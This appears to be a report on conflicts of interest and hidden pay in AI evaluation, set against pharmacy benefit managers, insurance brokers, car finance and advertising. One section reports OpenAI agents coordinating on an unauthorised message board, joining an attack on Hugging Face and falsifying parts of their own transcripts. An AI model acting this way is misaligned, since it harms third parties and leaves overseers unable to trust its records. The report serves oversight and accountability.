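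They found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4. Google had tested ten between January and March 2025, and academic laboratories had tested none. A developer could see how each variant did, release the best one and never disclose the others. According to Live Science's *AI benchmarking platform is helping top companies rig their model performances*, LMArena denied that developers could pick their best score, because only a model that the developer releases gets a public score. But a developer that chooses which of 27 tested variants to release is in effect choosing the score too.

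The two sides disagree most about how much this raises scores. The paper's simulations are inconsistent. One passage reports a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, and another reports about 50 points from twenty. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objected that the simulated gain depends on how widely the researchers assumed the scores would vary, which they had chosen arbitrarily. The gain does depend on that assumption, because it is a multiple of the standard deviation, σ. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

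Singh and colleagues also ran a small experiment on the real leaderboard, submitting two identical copies of one Cohere model without telling the operator. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the difference is within the expected noise because the margins of error, roughly 20 points either way, overlap. Even if the scoring method is sound, a developer can exploit that noise by keeping the best of several attempts. If the margins are 95% intervals, the standard deviation is about 10 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average.

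This kind of error fades as people vote on the released model. If the operator pools 3,000 old votes with 3,000 new ones, an 11-point bias falls to about 5.5. I

It does not fade when the variants differ in quality. Two versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models ranked between them, though some of that gap may also be due to chance. LMArena sees finding the better version as a benefit of private testing, since a good benchmark should help people find the best model. That is reasonable if Arena voters reward the qualities that other users need, but Llama 4 gave some reason to doubt that they do. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the version on the leaderboard was customised to appeal to human voters. LMArena then released more than 2,000 contest records from its logs and added the publicly available version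 to the site.

### Who received the Arena's data

Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all the data on the Arena and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, had received 29.7% combined. The researchers could not see what the operator had sent to each company, so they inferred these shares from how many contests each company's models had played.

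LMArena answered that open models accounted for 40.9% of the leaderboard. That is close to the paper's total of 38.6%, which includes 8.9% for 41 fully open-source models. The main disagreement is over how the operator should divide the contests among models. On its busiest day, a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of contests, compared with a maximum of 3.3% for the start-up Reka. LMArena says it shows the best models more often because users prefer them.

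Singh and colleagues tested whether the data helps by training three versions of a small model that differed only in the share of Arena data in the training mix. They ran each version on ArenaHard, 500 difficult prompts taken from the Arena, with another AI model as the judge.

| Share of Arena data in training | Wins against a Llama model on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
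| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test without human voters, so the result cannot show a similar gain on the live leaderboard. The gain there may be a different size, but training on Arena data probably still raises a model's ranking, because ArenaHard scores track Arena rankings closely and Arena prompts often recur. Of the prompts that Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% came up again word for word in January. The experiment shows that Google and OpenAI had a reason to train on their share of the data, but not that they did so.

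### What the operator changed and what it sells

LMArena adopted some of the paper's recommendations. Under its *Leaderboard Policy*, as updated in September 2025, it marks a model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive if voters tested the model before release. In its first reply, the company had promised this label only for developers that had tested more than ten models in parallel. It also began a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had counted 205 models that LMArena had quietly stopped showing, compared with 47 on its official list.

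The operator did not ban developers from withdrawing results or publish a cap on the number of variants, the two recommendations that would have limited private testing most. The 2025 policy lets every developer test several variants, subject to capacity, and withdraw them. The operator privately gives the developer the results, along with conversation data to help improve the model. The policy also states that anyone can audit the leaderboard using the published data, and that the company publishes only a fraction of what it collects. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, repeats both statements. An outsider can use the published data to check the scoring formula, but not to count the private variants that a developer tested and dropped.

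Since September 2025 LMArena has also sold evaluations to companies whose models it ranks. LMArena's *AI Evaluations* describes a service with detailed analysis, representative samples of user feedback and guaranteed delivery times. LMArena (2026) named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies it works with, and The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) put its annualised revenue at $100 million by June 2026. LMArena promises to rank all public models by the same method regardless of commercial interest. Nothing in these sources suggests that paying customers rank higher, but readers who want to check don't have the complete logs, which LMArena holds.

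### How logs lock in a client

By removing old models, the operator can also make scores impossible to compare. The Bradley–Terry model can rank two AI models that were never matched against each other if they were matched against common opponents. But suppose the AI models form two groups, and no model in one group was ever matched against a model in the other. Multiplying every strength π in the second group by ten changes none of the win probabilities within it, because the tens cancel out in π_i/(π_i + π_j). The votes therefore cannot be used to determine which group is stronger.

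Removing models can distort a ranking even when the groups stay connected. Singh and colleagues simulated four models while the mix of prompts gradually shifted from one kind of task to another. When they withdrew one model halfway through, the ranking of all four changed, because the withdrawn model's record covered only the earlier prompts.

A client that changes evaluators may also be unable to compare its old and new scores without the old logs, because the scores come from different tasks and scoring rules. This gives the current evaluator leverage when the contract comes up for renewal.

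Economists call this hold-up. Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian described it in 1978 with the example of a printer who installs a press to serve one publisher. The press costs $5,500 a day to own and run, and the publisher agrees to pay that much. The next-best customer would pay only $3,500, so once the press is installed, the publisher can push the price down almost that far without losing the printer. The three economists called the $2,000 difference an appropriable quasi-rent, meaning income that one side can capture because the other has made an investment that is worth less elsewhere. Their remedies were long-term contracts and common ownership.

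In evaluation, the client's investment is its test history. Take the hospital that hired a vendor to test chatbots for sorting patients, and suppose it now pays $200,000 a year to retest the one it chose. A rival offers the same service at the same price. To give the hospital a comparable history, the rival would have to retest three earlier versions of the chatbot at $50,000 each, and it would charge $30,000 for set-up. Switching therefore costs $180,000. For a renewal of T years, the most the current vendor can charge per year before the hospital saves money by leaving is

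rival's annual fee + switching cost / T.

With a three-year renewal, that comes to $260,000, or 30% more than the rival's price. If the hospital had its old logs, the rival could rescore the recorded answers for perhaps $10,000 per version instead of rerunning the tests. The switching cost would fall to $60,000 and the highest fee to $220,000. Custody of the logs is worth up to $120,000 to the vendor over three years. If the chatbot's developer has withdrawn the earlier versions, the rival cannot retest them and needs the old logs to make the comparison.

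An evaluator that expects to profit from renewals may discount the first contract, as in DeAngelo's account of auditing. With enough competition at the start, the hospital might lose no money overall, but it would still find it harder to dismiss an evaluator it had stopped trusting. Because locked-in clients are slower to leave, the evaluator loses less if someone exposes a concealment, which means a lower L in the previous section's honesty condition. A clause in the first contract that gives the hospital copies of its logs would avoid most of this problem, and it is easiest to obtain before the hospital has any history to lose.

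Hold-up can also work against the evaluator. An evaluator may spend weeks learning one developer's internal systems, and that knowledge is of little use elsewhere. If the developer also holds the logs, it can prevent the evaluator from finishing the work.

### OpenAI's logs of the Hugging Face attack

The 2026 investigation of the attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented case of a developer holding the logs. OpenAI's agents had found a way to communicate on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research went to OpenAI to study what the agents had done and why. METR took no fee, but its team analysed the data with OpenAI's models, using about $400,000 in free credits.

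OpenAI set the period the investigation covered. The two sides agreed on seven questions, none of which covered the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. The main evidence was the message board's contents and a set of transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI held both and chose which transcripts to provide.

| Visit | Transcripts available | What the investigators could establish |
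|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | Too little for confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | The agents' reasoning in more detail, and that most of the relevant activity was missing |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A nearly complete account of message-board activity in the period covered |

The plan had been for a single two-day visit. OpenAI provided the full message-board data late on the second day, and the investigators noted in their first draft that they did not know how complete the transcripts were. On 3 August they proposed a broader set of data, but offered to continue with what they had if they could describe its limits. OpenAI accepted the offer to continue, saying it would need substantial extra time to assemble the broader set.

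During the second visit, the investigators measured what was missing from their set of transcripts by taking a random sample of messages from the board and looking for the agents that had written them. Of 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack, they could trace only three to a transcript in their set. OpenAI repeated the analysis with a larger sample and found that the set covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then invited the investigators back and gave them almost 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time OpenAI had selected the transcripts with a simple search for agents that had used the board. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 99 to agents in the enlarged set.

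The extra transcripts let the investigators see who had written and read which messages, and so reconstruct how the agents had organised large joint projects. The investigators also discovered that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, which the investigators had not known after the second visit.

None of this shows that OpenAI tried to hide anything. The company was still investigating the incident, had chosen the early transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, and confirmed the gap using its own data. But the investigators could discover the gap only because they could compare the transcripts with a second record, the message board, and many evaluators have no such record.

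Even the final visit fell short of what METR had recommended for such investigations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wanted investigators to be able to run every model involved and to search the training data for similar incidents. OpenAI said it had shut down the main model and that its own researchers could not use it either. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training.

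### How the investigators wrote their report

OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work, but it could remove any other non-public information. The private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the published version, citing intellectual property, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed details of the main model's training and part of the method for estimating how much activity was missing.

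METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. Readers cannot see the removed text, so they have to trust METR on this. A person familiar with the AI companies' past dealings with evaluators told Reuters that what a company treats as intellectual property can overlap with what outsiders need to judge a model's risk.

The investigators also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. In a footnote, they disclosed that they had worried about discouraging AI companies from inviting outside investigations of serious incidents, and that this worry "impacted judgment calls we made" in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They stood by their substantive conclusions.

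This resembles an auditor staying silent to keep a client, except that no fee was involved and the motive was partly public-spirited. If harsh reports make companies stop inviting investigators, the public learns less about the next incident. But the same reasoning can justify softening any report, and the investigators did not specify which judgement calls it had affected. Although their openness makes deliberate concealment less likely, readers cannot tell how different the report would have been if OpenAI had been required to let them in.

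The investigators praised OpenAI for sharing unredacted transcripts, answering their questions during a busy period and raising the limits on how quickly they could analyse data. They called the exercise an excellent precedent. The increase from 80 transcripts to 1,300 supports some of that praise. The praise itself is weaker evidence, because the investigators had just explained that they wanted companies to keep inviting investigators.

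## How intermediaries in other industries earned money their clients could not see

In the Hugging Face investigation, the developer held the records and the investigators took no fee. In several older trades, one intermediary has both held the records and had a large say over the price, so clients could overpay for years without being able to prove it. They were paying hidden compensation, which is either a benefit an intermediary receives from someone other than its client or a margin the client cannot see.

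### Spread pricing and retained rebates

US health plans hire pharmacy benefit managers to run their drug coverage. These managers build pharmacy networks, process claims and negotiate with drug makers. The three largest, CVS Caremark, Express Scripts and Optum Rx, handled nearly 80% of the roughly 6.6 billion prescriptions that US pharmacies filled in 2023. That figure comes from a July 2024 Federal Trade Commission (FTC) report, summarised in Drug Topics' *PBMs Significantly Marked Up Specialty Generic Drugs*.

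The manager has one contract with the plan and another with the pharmacy. If it charges the plan $20 for a generic drug and pays the pharmacy $14, it keeps the $6 difference, known as the spread. The plan and the pharmacy each see only their own price. Reading the contract may not help the plan, because the contract can guarantee an average rate over the year without fixing the price of any single prescription.

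Ohio was the first state to publish a full year of data on the spread. The Ohio Auditor of State (2018) compared what five Medicaid plans (public insurance for people on low incomes) paid their managers with what those managers paid pharmacies. The comparison covered 39.4 million prescriptions between April 2017 and March 2018.

| Drug type | Plans paid managers | Managers kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
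| Brand-name | $1,246.1 million | $9.8 million | 0.8% |
| Generic | $662.7 million | $208.4 million | 31.4% |
| Specialty | $617.6 million | $6.6 million | 1.1% |
| All | $2,526.5 million | $224.8 million | 8.9% |

Pharmacies therefore received about $454 million for generics, and the managers added 46% to that. Four of the five plans used CVS Caremark, which did not let them see what it paid pharmacies.

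Managers took the spread in place of fees for work such as processing claims, so it was not all profit. A consultant to the state estimated that fees for this work would be $0.95 to $1.90 per prescription, against an average spread of $5.71. Even at $1.90, the work would have cost about $75 million, leaving the managers with another $150 million. The auditor had not verified the estimate and warned that it might omit some services.

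The managers argued that spread contracts were the best way to contain costs. The Ohio Department of Medicaid gave them some support, reporting that their pricing saved taxpayers at least $145 million a year compared with the state paying pharmacies directly. That comparison did not yet fully account for rebates. Even if it is right, a manager can cost less than the alternative and still keep more than its client would have agreed to. The managers also said that transparency would raise drug prices by reducing competition. This is a better argument against publishing prices where rivals can read them than against showing them to the client in confidence.

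Rebates are payments from drug makers, usually in return for a place on the plan's list of preferred drugs. They can distort a manager's choice of drug as well as the drug's price. Suppose drug A costs $300 and comes with a $100 rebate, while drug B works equally well, costs $180 and has no rebate. If the manager keeps a fifth of all rebates, it earns $20 on A and nothing on B. The plan gets the other $80, so it pays $220 for A, which is $40 more than it would pay for B. A contract that gives the plan "all rebates" may not prevent this if the manager can call part of the payment a fee. The Ohio auditor heard concerns about such relabelling but did not investigate them.

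Managers can also earn money through pharmacies they own. In January 2025 the FTC published a second report, covering 51 specialty generic drugs from 2017 to 2022. Pharmacies affiliated with the three big managers took in $7.3 billion more than the drugs' estimated acquisition cost, according to Fierce Healthcare's *FTC: Big 3 PBMs generated $7.3B from specialty generic drug markups*. The pharmacies had to pay staff and other costs out of the $7.3 billion, so it is not a measure of profit. In the same report, the FTC estimated that the managers earned $1.4 billion from spread pricing, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *FTC Releases Second Interim Report*.

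Affiliated pharmacies weaken the most obvious remedy, a pass-through contract. Under such a contract, the manager charges a flat fee and bills the plan what it paid the pharmacy. But if the manager pays its own pharmacy $500 for a drug that cost the pharmacy $100, the parent company still has a $400 margin even though the spread is zero.

### Federal reforms of 2025 and 2026

The House passed some restrictions on benefit managers in 2025, but the Senate removed them from the bill, according to Mintz's *PBM Policy And Legislative Update* (2025). Congress then passed a broader set in February 2026. Managers will have to pass on every rebate to employers' health plans, according to Groom Law Group's *Drug Pricing and Plan Contracting Practices Under Scrutiny* (2026). They will also have to give large plans drug-by-drug reports showing what the plan paid, what the pharmacy received and the difference.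 For drugs from affiliated pharmacies, the reports must include acquisition costs, which would reveal the $400 margin in the example.

The law does not ban spread pricing in employers' plans, and it lets managers charge fees for genuine services. A manager that loses its rebate income could try to recover it either way. Clients will be able to see a wider spread in the reports, but they may find it harder to judge whether a new fee is reasonable. California is stricter, having banned spread pricing and given managers a legal duty to act in their clients' best interests (Mondaq, *California SB 41*, 2025). For Medicare's drug plans, which mainly serve older people, Congress chose flat fees from January 2028 (Crowell & Moring, *Consolidated Appropriations Act Introduces Sweeping Reforms for Pharmacy Benefit Managers*).

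The Labor Department added its own rule on 29 October 2026. Before signing or renewing a contract with a large employer that funds its own health plan, a pharmacy benefit manager must disclose the income it expects from spreads, drug makers and other sources. National Law Review's *PBM Transparency Moves Forward* (2026) reports that the manager must later explain overages of 5% or more in some categories. The rule applies to plan years starting in or after July 2027, and the rebate requirement follows in August 2028, according to National Law Review's *DOL Final Rule Aims to Increase Drug Price Transparency* (2026). There is no evidence yet on how either will work.

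### Commissions from the other side

An insurance broker helps a business choose an insurer, and the insurer usually pays the broker a percentage of the premium. Some insurers also pay a contingent commission, a bonus that depends on how much business the broker sends them over a year or how profitable that business is. Suppose an insurer pays 5% of all the premiums a broker has placed with it, but only if the total passes $20 million. A broker that has placed $19.5 million has another client with a $1 million premium. Placing that client with the insurer raises the total to $20.5 million and earns the broker a bonus of $1,025,000, which is more than the client's whole premium. The client could not calculate the bonus from its own contract, because the amount depends on the broker's other clients.

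In October 2004 Eliot Spitzer, New York's attorney general, sued Marsh, then the world's largest insurance broker. Its parent company had earned about $800 million in contingent commissions from insurers in 2003. Spitzer alleged that Marsh steered clients towards the insurers that paid it most, and that it asked other insurers for fake bids to make the chosen insurer's bid look competitive. In one example from the complaint, ACE raised its quote from $990,000 to $1.1 million at Marsh's request so that its rival AIG would keep the business. The client had little chance of noticing, because it saw only the bids that Marsh showed it.

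Marsh settled in January 2005. It apologised, agreed to pay clients $850 million and gave up contingent commissions. In a 2006 paper, the economists David Cummins and Neil Doherty defended these commissions, arguing that a bonus tied to profitability gives the broker a reason to bring an insurer good risks, so insurers trust the broker's selection and bid more aggressively. That may be true of honest bonuses, but it does not justify fake bids. In 2010 New York allowed Marsh and two other large brokers to accept contingent commissions again, with disclosure.

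Car dealers in the UK had even more direct control over the price. Most British buyers pay for a car on credit, and the dealer usually arranges the loan. Under a discretionary commission, the lender let the dealer choose the interest rate within limits and paid the dealer more for a higher rate. Suppose the lender's minimum is 5% on a £10,000 loan repaid monthly over four years, and the dealer sets 9%. The customer pays about £890 more in interest. If the dealer gets half of that, it earns about £445.

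In *Our work on motor finance* (2019), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, examined about 1,000 agreements from 20 motor finance lenders with roughly 60% of the market. It compared commissions with interest costs, controlling for customers' credit scores, loan size and other factors. Under one common type of discretionary commission, a fairly high commission was associated with about £1,100 more interest on a typical £10,000 loan than a fairly low one. When lenders paid dealers a flat fee, the link disappeared. The FCA estimated that commissions linked to the interest rate were costing these lenders' customers £300 million a year, and it banned discretionary commissions from January 2021.

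Many customers sued over commissions that car dealers had not disclosed or had only hinted at. In the UK Supreme Court case *Hopcraft and another (Res) v Close Brothers Limited (App)* (2025), three sets of customers argued that these commissions were bribes. English law treats a secret payment as a bribe only if the recipient owes someone else single-minded loyalty. The court held that car dealers do not owe their customers such loyalty, because everyone can see that a dealer is trying to sell a car.

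One of the three, Marcus Johnson, won on the different ground that his relationship with the lender was unfair under consumer credit law. The dealer's commission was 55% of the total he paid for the credit. The documents also described a "select panel of lenders" without revealing that one lender had the right of first refusal. The court said that failing to disclose a commission does not necessarily make a loan unfair, and that the size of the commission and any misleading statements also matter.

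The FCA then announced a compensation scheme in *Millions of car finance customers to get payouts this year* (2026). The scheme covers 12.1 million loans made between 2007 and 2024. Customers qualify if nobody clearly told them about a discretionary commission, a high commission or an exclusive tie to a lender. The average payment would be about £830, and the total would be £7.5 billion if three-quarters of eligible customers claim. Commissions of up to £120 or £150, depending on the date, do not count, because the FCA thinks they were too small to influence anyone.

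Three lenders and a consumer group have challenged the scheme, and a tribunal suspended parts of it in July 2026. The tribunal will hear the case in February and March 2027, according to Legal 500's *Motor Finance Update* (2026). On 26 November the FCA admitted that it had put a small group of loans in the wrong category. LBC's *Motor finance redress set for more delays as FCA admits calculation errors* reported that the errors change the average payment by less than £10 but could delay the case further.

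### How commissions change advice

In their 2012 paper *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks*, the economists Roman Inderst and Marco Ottaviani model an adviser who helps a customer choose between two products, A and B. The adviser studies the customer's needs and estimates a probability q that A is the better match. An adviser who recommends the wrong product suffers a loss w from complaints, lost business or a guilty conscience. Seller A pays the adviser a commission f_A, and seller B pays f_B.

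Recommending A earns f_A but risks an expected cost of (1 − q)w. Recommending B earns f_B and risks qw. The adviser therefore recommends A when

q ≥ 1/2 − (f_A − f_B)/(2w).

If the commissions are equal, the adviser recommends whichever product is more likely to suit the customer. If A pays $400 more and w is $1,000, the threshold falls to 0.3, so the adviser recommends A even when B has a 70% chance of being the better match. Once the difference in commissions reaches w, the adviser recommends A to everyone.

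Small distortions are hard to notice. Suppose q is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across customers. An unbiased adviser would pick the right product 75% of the time, and the adviser with a $400 incentive 71% of the time. The commission changes the advice for one customer in five, mostly in close calls where the other product might have been no better. An evaluator could likewise help a developer by settling every close scoring decision in its favour.

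Inderst and Ottaviani also found that commissions can improve efficiency by leading advisers to send more customers to the product that is cheaper to supply. A seller with lower costs earns more on each sale, so it can afford a higher commission. If the law forces sellers to disclose commissions, customers put less trust in recommendations that earn the adviser a high commission, and sellers have less reason to offer one. The low-cost seller may then cut its commission the most and lose business to a less efficient rival.

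This defence of commissions does not apply well to safety evaluation. An efficient insurer can afford to pay higher commissions, but the developer willing to pay most for a favourable safety report may be the one whose model has a dangerous flaw.

*How (Not) to Pay for Advice*, a second 2012 paper by Inderst and Ottaviani, shows that the effects of commissions depend on what customers believe. Wary customers know that the seller pays the adviser and discount the advice accordingly. For them, a commission can be useful because it gives the adviser a reason to find out what they need. Naive customers think the advice is unbiased, so sellers can charge them high prices and use part of the money to pay the adviser. In this model, disclosure and a ban on commissions both help naive customers, but a ban may leave the adviser with little reason to do careful work. A flat fee for evaluators has the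 same weakness, since a careless evaluator earns as much as a thorough one.

### Missing money in advertising

Advertisers usually buy space and airtime through an agency. If an agency's clients together spend $10 million with a broadcaster, the broadcaster may return 5% to the agency's parent company as cash or free airtime. Each client sees an ordinary invoice for its own campaign. The agency may also buy airtime for itself at $100 and resell it to a client at $150 without revealing what it paid.

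The US Association of National Advertisers hired the investigations firm K2 Intelligence to find out how common these practices were. K2 interviewed about 150 people and reported in 2016 that hidden practices were pervasive. Its sources described cash rebates of between 1.67% and about 20% of spending, and mark-ups on resold airtime of roughly 30% to 90%. K2 named no agencies and kept its sources anonymous. The agencies' trade body called the report one-sided and inconclusive, partly because agencies could not respond to accusations that named none of them. The report is good evidence that rebates existed, but it can't show how much any client lost.

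Online advertising has a longer chain of intermediaries, with several technology companies between the advertiser and the website. ISBA, which represents British advertisers, hired the accounting firm PwC to trace the spending of 15 of them. The 2020 study found that websites received 51% of what the advertisers spent, agencies took 7%, and identifiable technology fees came to 27%. PwC could not attribute the remaining 15% to anyone.

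PwC did not establish that the missing 15% was stolen, though many readers took it that way. Possible explanations included undisclosed fees, fraud, currency conversion and records that didn't match. A second study in 2023 found that the unexplained share had fallen to 3% and the websites' share had risen to 65%. Better records could explain much of the fall in the unexplained share, since a fee that nobody could trace in 2020 may have been labelled correctly in 2023.

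### What investigators could learn from individual records

In most of these cases, investigators could measure hidden income only when they had records of individual transactions.

| Case | Who knew both sides of the deal | Evidence that investigators obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio drug benefits | The benefit manager | 39.4 million matched claims |
| Marsh | The broker | Internal emails and documents |
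| UK car finance | The lender and the dealer | About 1,000 loan agreements |
| Advertising rebates | The agency's parent company and the media seller | About 150 interviews |
| Online advertising | Nobody had the whole chain | 31 million matched adverts out of 267 million |

Averages can hide important differences. The Ohio Department of Medicaid had put the spread at 8.8% and the auditor put it at 8.9%, which looked modest until the auditor separated generics from other drugs. In car finance, a lender's average interest rate would not have shown whether dealers charged more because a customer was risky or because they earned more commission. The FCA could tell because each loan record included a credit score.

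Individual records can also clear an intermediary of suspicion. Independent pharmacists suspected that CVS Caremark was favouring CVS's own pharmacies. In the Ohio data, the average spread on generics was $5.63 at CVS pharmacies and $5.66 at independents, and the state's consultant found that independents received slightly more for the same type of drug. However, the auditor found a larger spread on specialty drugs at CVS pharmacies, $55.09 against $39.08. The data also left out fees that pharmacies pay back to managers, so they could not show conclusively whether CVS Caremark favoured CVS pharmacies.

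Because records were incomplete, PwC could trace only about 12% of the adverts in its study from advertiser to website. Its finding that 15% of the money was missing therefore applies only to those adverts. The share missing from the rest might have been higher or lower.

Legal powers help investigators get records, though not always quickly. The FTC began its study of benefit managers in June 2022, with the power to demand documents, and published nothing for two years. A concurring statement by FTC commissioner Andrew Ferguson (2025) quotes the agency's chair, Lina Khan, saying that the companies had failed to supply information on time. The Ohio auditor got its data sooner but had to promise confidentiality, according to USA Today Network's *Ohio Medicaid drug audit calls for transparency, highlights pharmacy closures*. The auditor's office then refused to release the data behind its analysis,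 so outsiders could not check the calculations.

### How AI evaluation compares

The closest match to a benefit manager is a commercial vendor that tests AI products on its own platform and also sets the price. If the vendor bills the hospital comparing three chatbots $20,000 for using the models, and one of the three developers has given the vendor $15,000 in free credits, the vendor has in effect kept a rebate. If the other two developers offer no credits, the vendor also earns more by running extra tests on the first developer's chatbot or by recommending it for next year's testing programme. The hospital would need both the usage records and the vendor's agreements with developers to notice this.

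When a developer hires the evaluator, everyone may know who pays, as they do when a company that issues a bond pays for its credit rating. The evaluator's hope of future work or access is hidden, however, and the methods that exposed spread pricing would not find it because it need not appear in any invoice.

Payments are also easier to check than judgements, because both the payer and the recipient have a record of them. Only some facts about an evaluation have a second record. If an evaluator skips attempts that it promised to run, the developer's servers will show too few requests, but they will not show whether the evaluator chose easy tasks or graded the answers leniently.

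The small number of evaluations is another obstacle. The FCA could detect biased interest rates in about 1,000 loans because they were similar products with the same few measurable differences. There are far fewer frontier evaluations, and each involves a different model, set of tests and degree of access. If evaluators that took developers' money reported fewer flaws, statisticians would struggle to tell whether the evaluators were biased or the models were different.

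Evaluators that sell themselves as independent may face a stricter legal standard than car dealers. The UK Supreme Court said that a duty of loyalty can arise when someone must give information or advice on a disinterested basis. An evaluator that promises a buyer impartial advice seems closer to that description than a car dealer does. But the court also held that a contractual promise alone does not create such a duty, and members of the public usually have no contract with the evaluator.

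Compensation would also be harder to calculate. The FCA can estimate what a fair loan would have cost and order the lender to refund the difference. If a paid evaluator hides a flaw that later helps someone attack a hospital's network, refunding the evaluation fee would cover almost none of the harm.

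## Money and business ties in AI evaluation, and whether disclosure helps

Nobody has traced AI evaluators' income the way the Ohio auditor traced drug payments. Outsiders know about this income mainly from announcements, a few published contract terms and the evaluators' own disclosures. These sources show that developers give evaluators several kinds of benefits, but seldom show how much each is worth.

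### Forms of payment

Cash is the simplest financial tie between an AI developer and its outside evaluators. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) states that the company offers to pay all its outside assessors in money, API credits or both, that some decline, and that no payment depends on the results.

API credits let an evaluator use a developer's models for free. If the evaluator can use them only to test that developer's models, they cover a cost and leave no profit. Credits it can use for any purpose are closer to a grant. METR takes no fees, but NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR uses tokens from AI companies for its research and engineering as well as its evaluations. In a disclosure quoted by NPR, METR said that free computing and work with unreleased models incentivize "a cordial relationship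 with AI companies".

An evaluator could also earn a hidden margin on what it buys for a client. Suppose a vendor gets a 20% discount on $100,000 of model usage but bills its hospital client the full price. It also pays human graders $40 an hour for 1,000 hours and charges the hospital $90 an hour. The vendor keeps $70,000 that doesn't appear on the invoice, much as a pharmacy benefit manager keeps the difference between what it charges a health plan and what it pays pharmacies.

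| Form of payment | Example in AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| Cash fee | Anthropic pays Accenture |
| Compute or API credits | OpenAI gave METR about $400,000 in credits for the Hugging Face work |
| Money to build a benchmark | OpenAI funded FrontierMath |
| Equity in the evaluator | Meta owns part of Scale AI; Anthropic invested in Goodfire |
| Other commercial work | Accenture and Anthropic run a joint business group |
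| Job offers | One evaluator discussed a job at Anthropic while assessing the company |
| Donations from investors in AI companies | Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, also funds AI safety groups |
| Mark-ups on compute or graders | Possible, but no public case |
| Pay that depends on the findings | Possible, but no public case |

The last two rows may be empty because the practices are rare or because they are hard to see. A mark-up would show only in the vendor's accounts, and both sides would want to hide a bonus for a clean report.

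### OpenAI and FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred very difficult mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. Mathematicians wrote the problems, and Epoch kept nearly all of them private so that AI models could not train on the answers. The best models at the time solved less than 2%. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored about 25%, and Epoch revised its paper to acknowledge OpenAI's support.

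Epoch explained in January 2025 that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems. OpenAI also had the solutions, except those to 50 problems, which Epoch was setting aside as a check. Some of the mathematicians did not know about OpenAI's role when they contributed.

Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch said that its contract had barred it from revealing the arrangement until around o3's launch, and that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. An OpenAI researcher said that the company had not used them to guide o3's development.

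In April 2025 Epoch tested the public release of o3, which scored about 10%. That score isn't directly comparable with the 25% from December, because OpenAI had tested a different version of the model, with more computing power and a different selection of problems. Stronger evidence came in January 2026, when Epoch tested a later model, GPT-5.2 Pro, on its hardest set of 48 problems. The model solved five (18%) of the 28 problems OpenAI had access to and ten (50%) of the 20 that Epoch had kept back. A model that had memorised solutions should have done better on the problems OpenAI held. But the samples are small, the two groups may differ in difficulty, and a result for GPT-5.2 Pro can't settle what happened with o3.

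Nobody has shown that OpenAI misused the problems. The late disclosure still did harm, because mathematicians could not make an informed choice about working on an OpenAI project, and readers of the December score could not take OpenAI's access into account.

The developer controlled when the evaluator could disclose, and developers can still write such terms. OpenAI's 2025 policy reproduces parts of its agreements with assessors, including a clause that makes the terms of the agreement confidential. An assessor bound by that clause would need OpenAI's permission to reveal its fee. OpenAI may often give permission, since several assessors have published some of their terms.

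Epoch AI now publishes who pays it. *Our funding* lists large AI companies such as Google among Epoch's clients, along with government agencies, energy organisations and investment firms.

### Meta's stake in Scale AI

Scale AI sells training data to AI developers. It also runs public leaderboards, known as SEAL, that rank those developers' models on tests whose questions Scale mostly keeps private. In February 2025 it became the first outside evaluator for the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI. Scale said the two would design tests together and Scale would run them. Developers could then choose whether to share their results with the institute.

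Four months later, Meta paid $14.3 billion for a non-voting 49% stake in Scale. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work but stayed on Scale's board. Scale said it remained independent and would continue to protect its customers' data.

Some customers left anyway. Google, which had planned to spend about $200 million with Scale that year according to press reports at the time, began looking for other suppliers, and OpenAI wound down its work with the company. They mainly worried that Meta might learn about their research from the data they ordered.

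These customers learned of the stake, judged the risk and took their money elsewhere. Disclosure works best when people can respond this way. Readers of the SEAL leaderboards learned of the stake at the same time, but they could not see whether Meta's engineers had access to the private questions, and they had no contract to cancel. There is no public evidence that Meta gained an advantage on the leaderboards, though outsiders would struggle to find any because Scale holds both the questions and the logs.

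### Accenture and Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic named Accenture, which it pays directly, as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. The two companies also have a joint business group, announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. NPR said that relationship was meant to promote businesses' use of Anthropic's tools.

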